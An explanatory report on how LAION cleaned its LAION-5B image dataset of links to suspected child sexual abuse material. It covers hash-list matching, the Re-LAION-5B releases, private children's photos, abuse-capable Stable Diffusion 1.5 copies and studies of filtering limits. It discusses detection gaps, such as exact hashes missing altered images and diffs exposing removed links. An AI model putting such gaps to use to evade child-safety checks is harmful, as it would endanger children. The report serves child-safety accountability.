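LAION had already computed hashes of its images in March 2023, after *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommended publishing such hashes to protect against swapped pictures.

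Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that exact hashes would make users throw out harmless images that someone had resized or cropped. When LAION reused the hashes to look for CSAM, the same weakness would leave altered copies of known abuse images in the dataset.

### What the lists matched

LAION's announcement gives the results of each comparison:

| Date in 2024 | Who supplied the list | Hashes | Matching entries |
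|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF (longer list) | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The full results from the three suppliers add up to

1,129 + 18 + 1,714 = 2,861.

LAION removed 2,236 entries, 625 fewer than the sum of the matches for each list, because some entries were on more than one list. An entry on both C3P's list and Thiel's, for example, counts twice in that sum.

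Without Thiel's list, LAION would have missed about half of the entries it removed. The C3P and IWF lists can account for at most 1,129 + 18 = 1,147 of them, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's list. His list was tiny compared with the 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, but he had searched with perceptual hashes and a classifier as well as exact hashes, so he could find altered and unreported images.

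### Why LAION deleted millions of other entries

Publishing the old list minus 2,236 links would have been dangerous, because many people still had the original and could have found the removed links by comparing the two versions. Thiel had explained this to Hendrix in December 2023, adding that the systems that host such datasets also log every change. He thought the data would need a much bigger overhaul, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children.

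LAION solved this by deleting tens of millions of other entries at the same time. By its own figures, it removed at least 65 million entries, so only about one in 29,000 of them was a suspected link to CSAM. Anyone with an old copy, or a dataset derived from one, can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were suspect.

### The two releases

LAION published two versions on 30 August 2024. For the first, Re-LAION-5B-research, it removed entries with an NSFW score above 0.95 if their text also contained words from a list of suspicious terms, which was based on advice from child-protection organisations. For the second, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, it also removed everything with a score above 0.45, whatever the text. LAION says these steps removed 1.1% and 3.0% of the original dataset, or 65 million and 176 million entries.

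The totals don't fit those percentages. LAION's Hugging Face page for the first version and LAION's page for the second give these sizes, in billions of entries:

| Captions | LAION-5B | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Other languages | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| No clear language | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Total | 5.85 | 5.52 | 5.35 |

LAION says it removed 65 million entries, which would leave about 5.79 billion in the research version. It gives the exact total as 5,526,641,167, so about 260 million more are missing, four times as many. The announcement doesn't explain the gap, and the English research-safe set, the most downloaded part, has no dataset card. LAION may also have dropped entries for which it had no hash, for example because the link was already dead in 2023. That would have been a sensible precaution, but this explanation is only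 a guess.

To download either version, users have to give their contact details and affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against industrial use, but the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, as the original dataset's licence did.

### The children's photos found by Human Rights Watch

In May 2024, while LAION was still cleaning the data, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch reported links to ordinary photos of children, which were legal but in many cases private. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found 170 photos of Brazilian children, including pictures of births, birthday parties and school presentations. Families had posted some of them on personal blogs years before LAION-5B existed, and few people had seen them. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name. The information attached to one photo of two sisters included both names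 and the hospital where the younger was born.

LAION confirmed on 1 June that the photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them, but by 16 August it had not told Human Rights Watch that it had done so. It disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim, and suggested that Human Rights Watch ask the families to take the pictures off the web. This advice had some merit, because deleting a link from the dataset leaves the photo online, but parents can't act on it unless they know that their child's picture is in the dataset.

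LAION removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent, although it said many of them led to nothing sensitive. On 3 September Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed the photos were gone from the new release. It had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the images it found. Its researchers had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or under 5,850 entries, so Re-LAION-5B probably still links to many similar photos.

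### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. It says the number "clearly refutes" claims that LAION-5B contained many thousands of such links.

The first statement is too strong, and the second doesn't follow from it. Exact hashes miss altered copies, even of images C3P knows, and no hash list covers material that nobody has reported. Thiel's guess that the true number was two to five times what he had found was about images his search had missed, so matching known files can't refute it.

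LAION's total is also 990 lower than the 3,226 entries Thiel suspected. At least 1,400 of his 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION doesn't say why. Some of those images may have disappeared or changed before LAION computed its hashes in 2023.

Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, as LAION says. Thiel had counted 1,008 validated links as live, and LAION concludes that the other 1,228 are very likely dead because he had used the same information from C3P. That reasoning is weak, since nearly half of the removed entries weren't on the list C3P gave LAION. Links being dead in 2024 also matters little for models trained in 2022, when the pictures may still have been online.

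The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has since checked another dataset by examining the images themselves. That dataset, NudeNet, contains more than 700,000 images and is used to build nudity detectors. In October 2025, C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images of known or suspected abuse and other harmful material involving minors, roughly one in 1,000. In LAION-5B, the 2,236 matches amount to about one in 80,000 of the entries with an NSFW score above 0.5. The two datasets came from different sources, so the NudeNet rate can't be used to estimate the rate in LAION-5B. It is still a reason to be wary of a low count based mostly on exact matches, especially as C3P hadn't searched NudeNet for images it didn't already know.

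C3P also found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Some tools that filter explicit images out of other datasets may therefore have been trained on abuse images.

### Old copies and trained models

Cleaning the official dataset doesn't change the copies that people already have. Hugging Face has blocked at least one copy of the original that someone else had uploaded. The notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. LAION has urged labs with private copies to switch to the new version or clean their data, but it can't force them to.

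The models trained on the old data are harder to deal with. Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models" and that developers had probably built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the early version he criticised most. He considered these models "a pretty clear net negative". People were using them to make sexual images of real children, including their own classmates.

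Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's report. Users downloaded it more than six million times in the month before its removal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). A Hugging Face spokesperson, asked for the article why the company still hosted the model, didn't answer directly but said that it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion. That model uses Safe Latent Diffusion, the method from Kersting's lab.

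The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. In the same article, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

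Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after Runway withdrew it. Another large platform kept the model, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse. Users have also uploaded new copies to Hugging Face. One copy comes with Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, edited to say that the copy is a mirror of the withdrawn original.

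### Would better filtering have prevented the harm?

Image generators can combine concepts, so a model trained on a dataset without any CSAM can still generate it. Some child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have promised to follow their recommendations.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this idea with a harmless substitute for illegal images. The best of more than 20 automatic methods recognised 94% of the pictures that showed children, so it would miss six million in a dataset that contained 100 million of them. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when people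 can download it and train it further.

Filtering also had side effects. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that models trained without pictures of children produced noticeably older women in response to the word "mother". Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety measures but don't reveal which ones they use or how well those measures work.

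For the research-safe version, LAION chose to remove explicit images rather than images of children. This isn't a complete solution either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had already used LAION's NSFW score to exclude explicit images from training, but Creţu and colleagues cite later work in which the resulting models still generated sexually explicit content.

### Who uses Re-LAION-5B?

LAION's projects page, *Open by default*, now lists older subsets under "historical datasets" and directs visitors to Re-LAION-5B. Other researchers have also accepted the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) draws a new dataset of 19 million images from it and repeats LAION's account of the 2,236 deletions. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of demographic imbalances, calls Re-LAION-5B the "clean version".

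It is hard to tell how many developers have trained models on Re-LAION-5B. Hugging Face lists 33 models as trained on the English research-safe set, but four of the six at the top of that list were last updated before its release, so they must have used the original data. The pages mentioned above show monthly downloads of this set ranging from about 1,800 to 12,000.

CommonPool, a larger dataset built from the same web archive, has been far more popular. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that users had downloaded it and its related datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, but LAION's deletions don't apply to it. CommonPool's creators had tried to remove explicit images and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues still found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated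 that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces.

Commercial developers may also still use LAION's data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that this is hard to assess because developers have become cautious about disclosing what they train on.

### Did openness make the dataset safer?

LAION had argued in its open letters that transparency makes AI safer. Beaumont wrote in LAION's release announcement for LAION-5B that an open dataset would let people investigate dangers that "may stay unreported or unnoticed" in closed ones.

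The Stanford study supports this claim. Thiel relied on LAION's published links, NSFW scores and embeddings, and told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the developers had been transparent about their training data. He suspected that closed image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit their data too. Human Rights Watch also said it could find the children's photos only because the dataset was open.

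However, nobody made proper use of that access for a long time. LAION-5B was public for more than 20 months before LAION withdrew it, and NudeNet had been available for over six years when C3P announced its findings. Even after a user reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry, seven months passed before anyone dealt with it.

LAION's argument that a broad community will find and fix problems also applies poorly to CSAM, because the law forbids most of that community to look for it. Thiel needed PhotoDNA and the help of C3P, which was legally permitted to view the images. Specialists like these need access to a dataset, but they could have it without the data being public.

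Openness could help more with personal photos, since people can legally search for pictures of themselves. Schuhmann and colleagues had hoped that people would find their photos through LAION's search page and then ask the websites to delete them. Hong and colleagues point out that the page is now offline, although people with the technical skills can run the software themselves. They also warn that strangers could use the same tool to collect information about someone. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

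Thiel did not think the benefits of openness justified leaving the old datasets online. He told 404 Media in December 2023 that he had first hoped to clean them but now thought they "kind of just need to be scratched". He said sites should stop offering them for download, though there might be a case for keeping copies for research. Later that month he told Hendrix that he wanted to find a way to make the data safe enough for researchers, and in 2024 he helped LAION clean it.

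LAION responds that an open approach remains "the most effective and safe one" because the whole community can keep checking and improving the data. It thanked Thiel for his work and conceded that automatic filters alone can't guarantee protection from CSAM. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P, and suggests a joint initiative to give researchers access to such lists. LAION also called on law enforcement to do more, since about 1,000 links to known CSAM were still live over a year after it assembled the dataset.

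LAION's recommendation is sound, but a company can check a private dataset against hash lists just as well as a public one. Such a check before release would have caught many of the images that were on the lists at the time. Publication allowed outsiders to discover that LAION had skipped the check and to help it clean up, but it also put the links into copies that LAION can't recall. A company that skipped the same check on private data would have spread fewer links, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.
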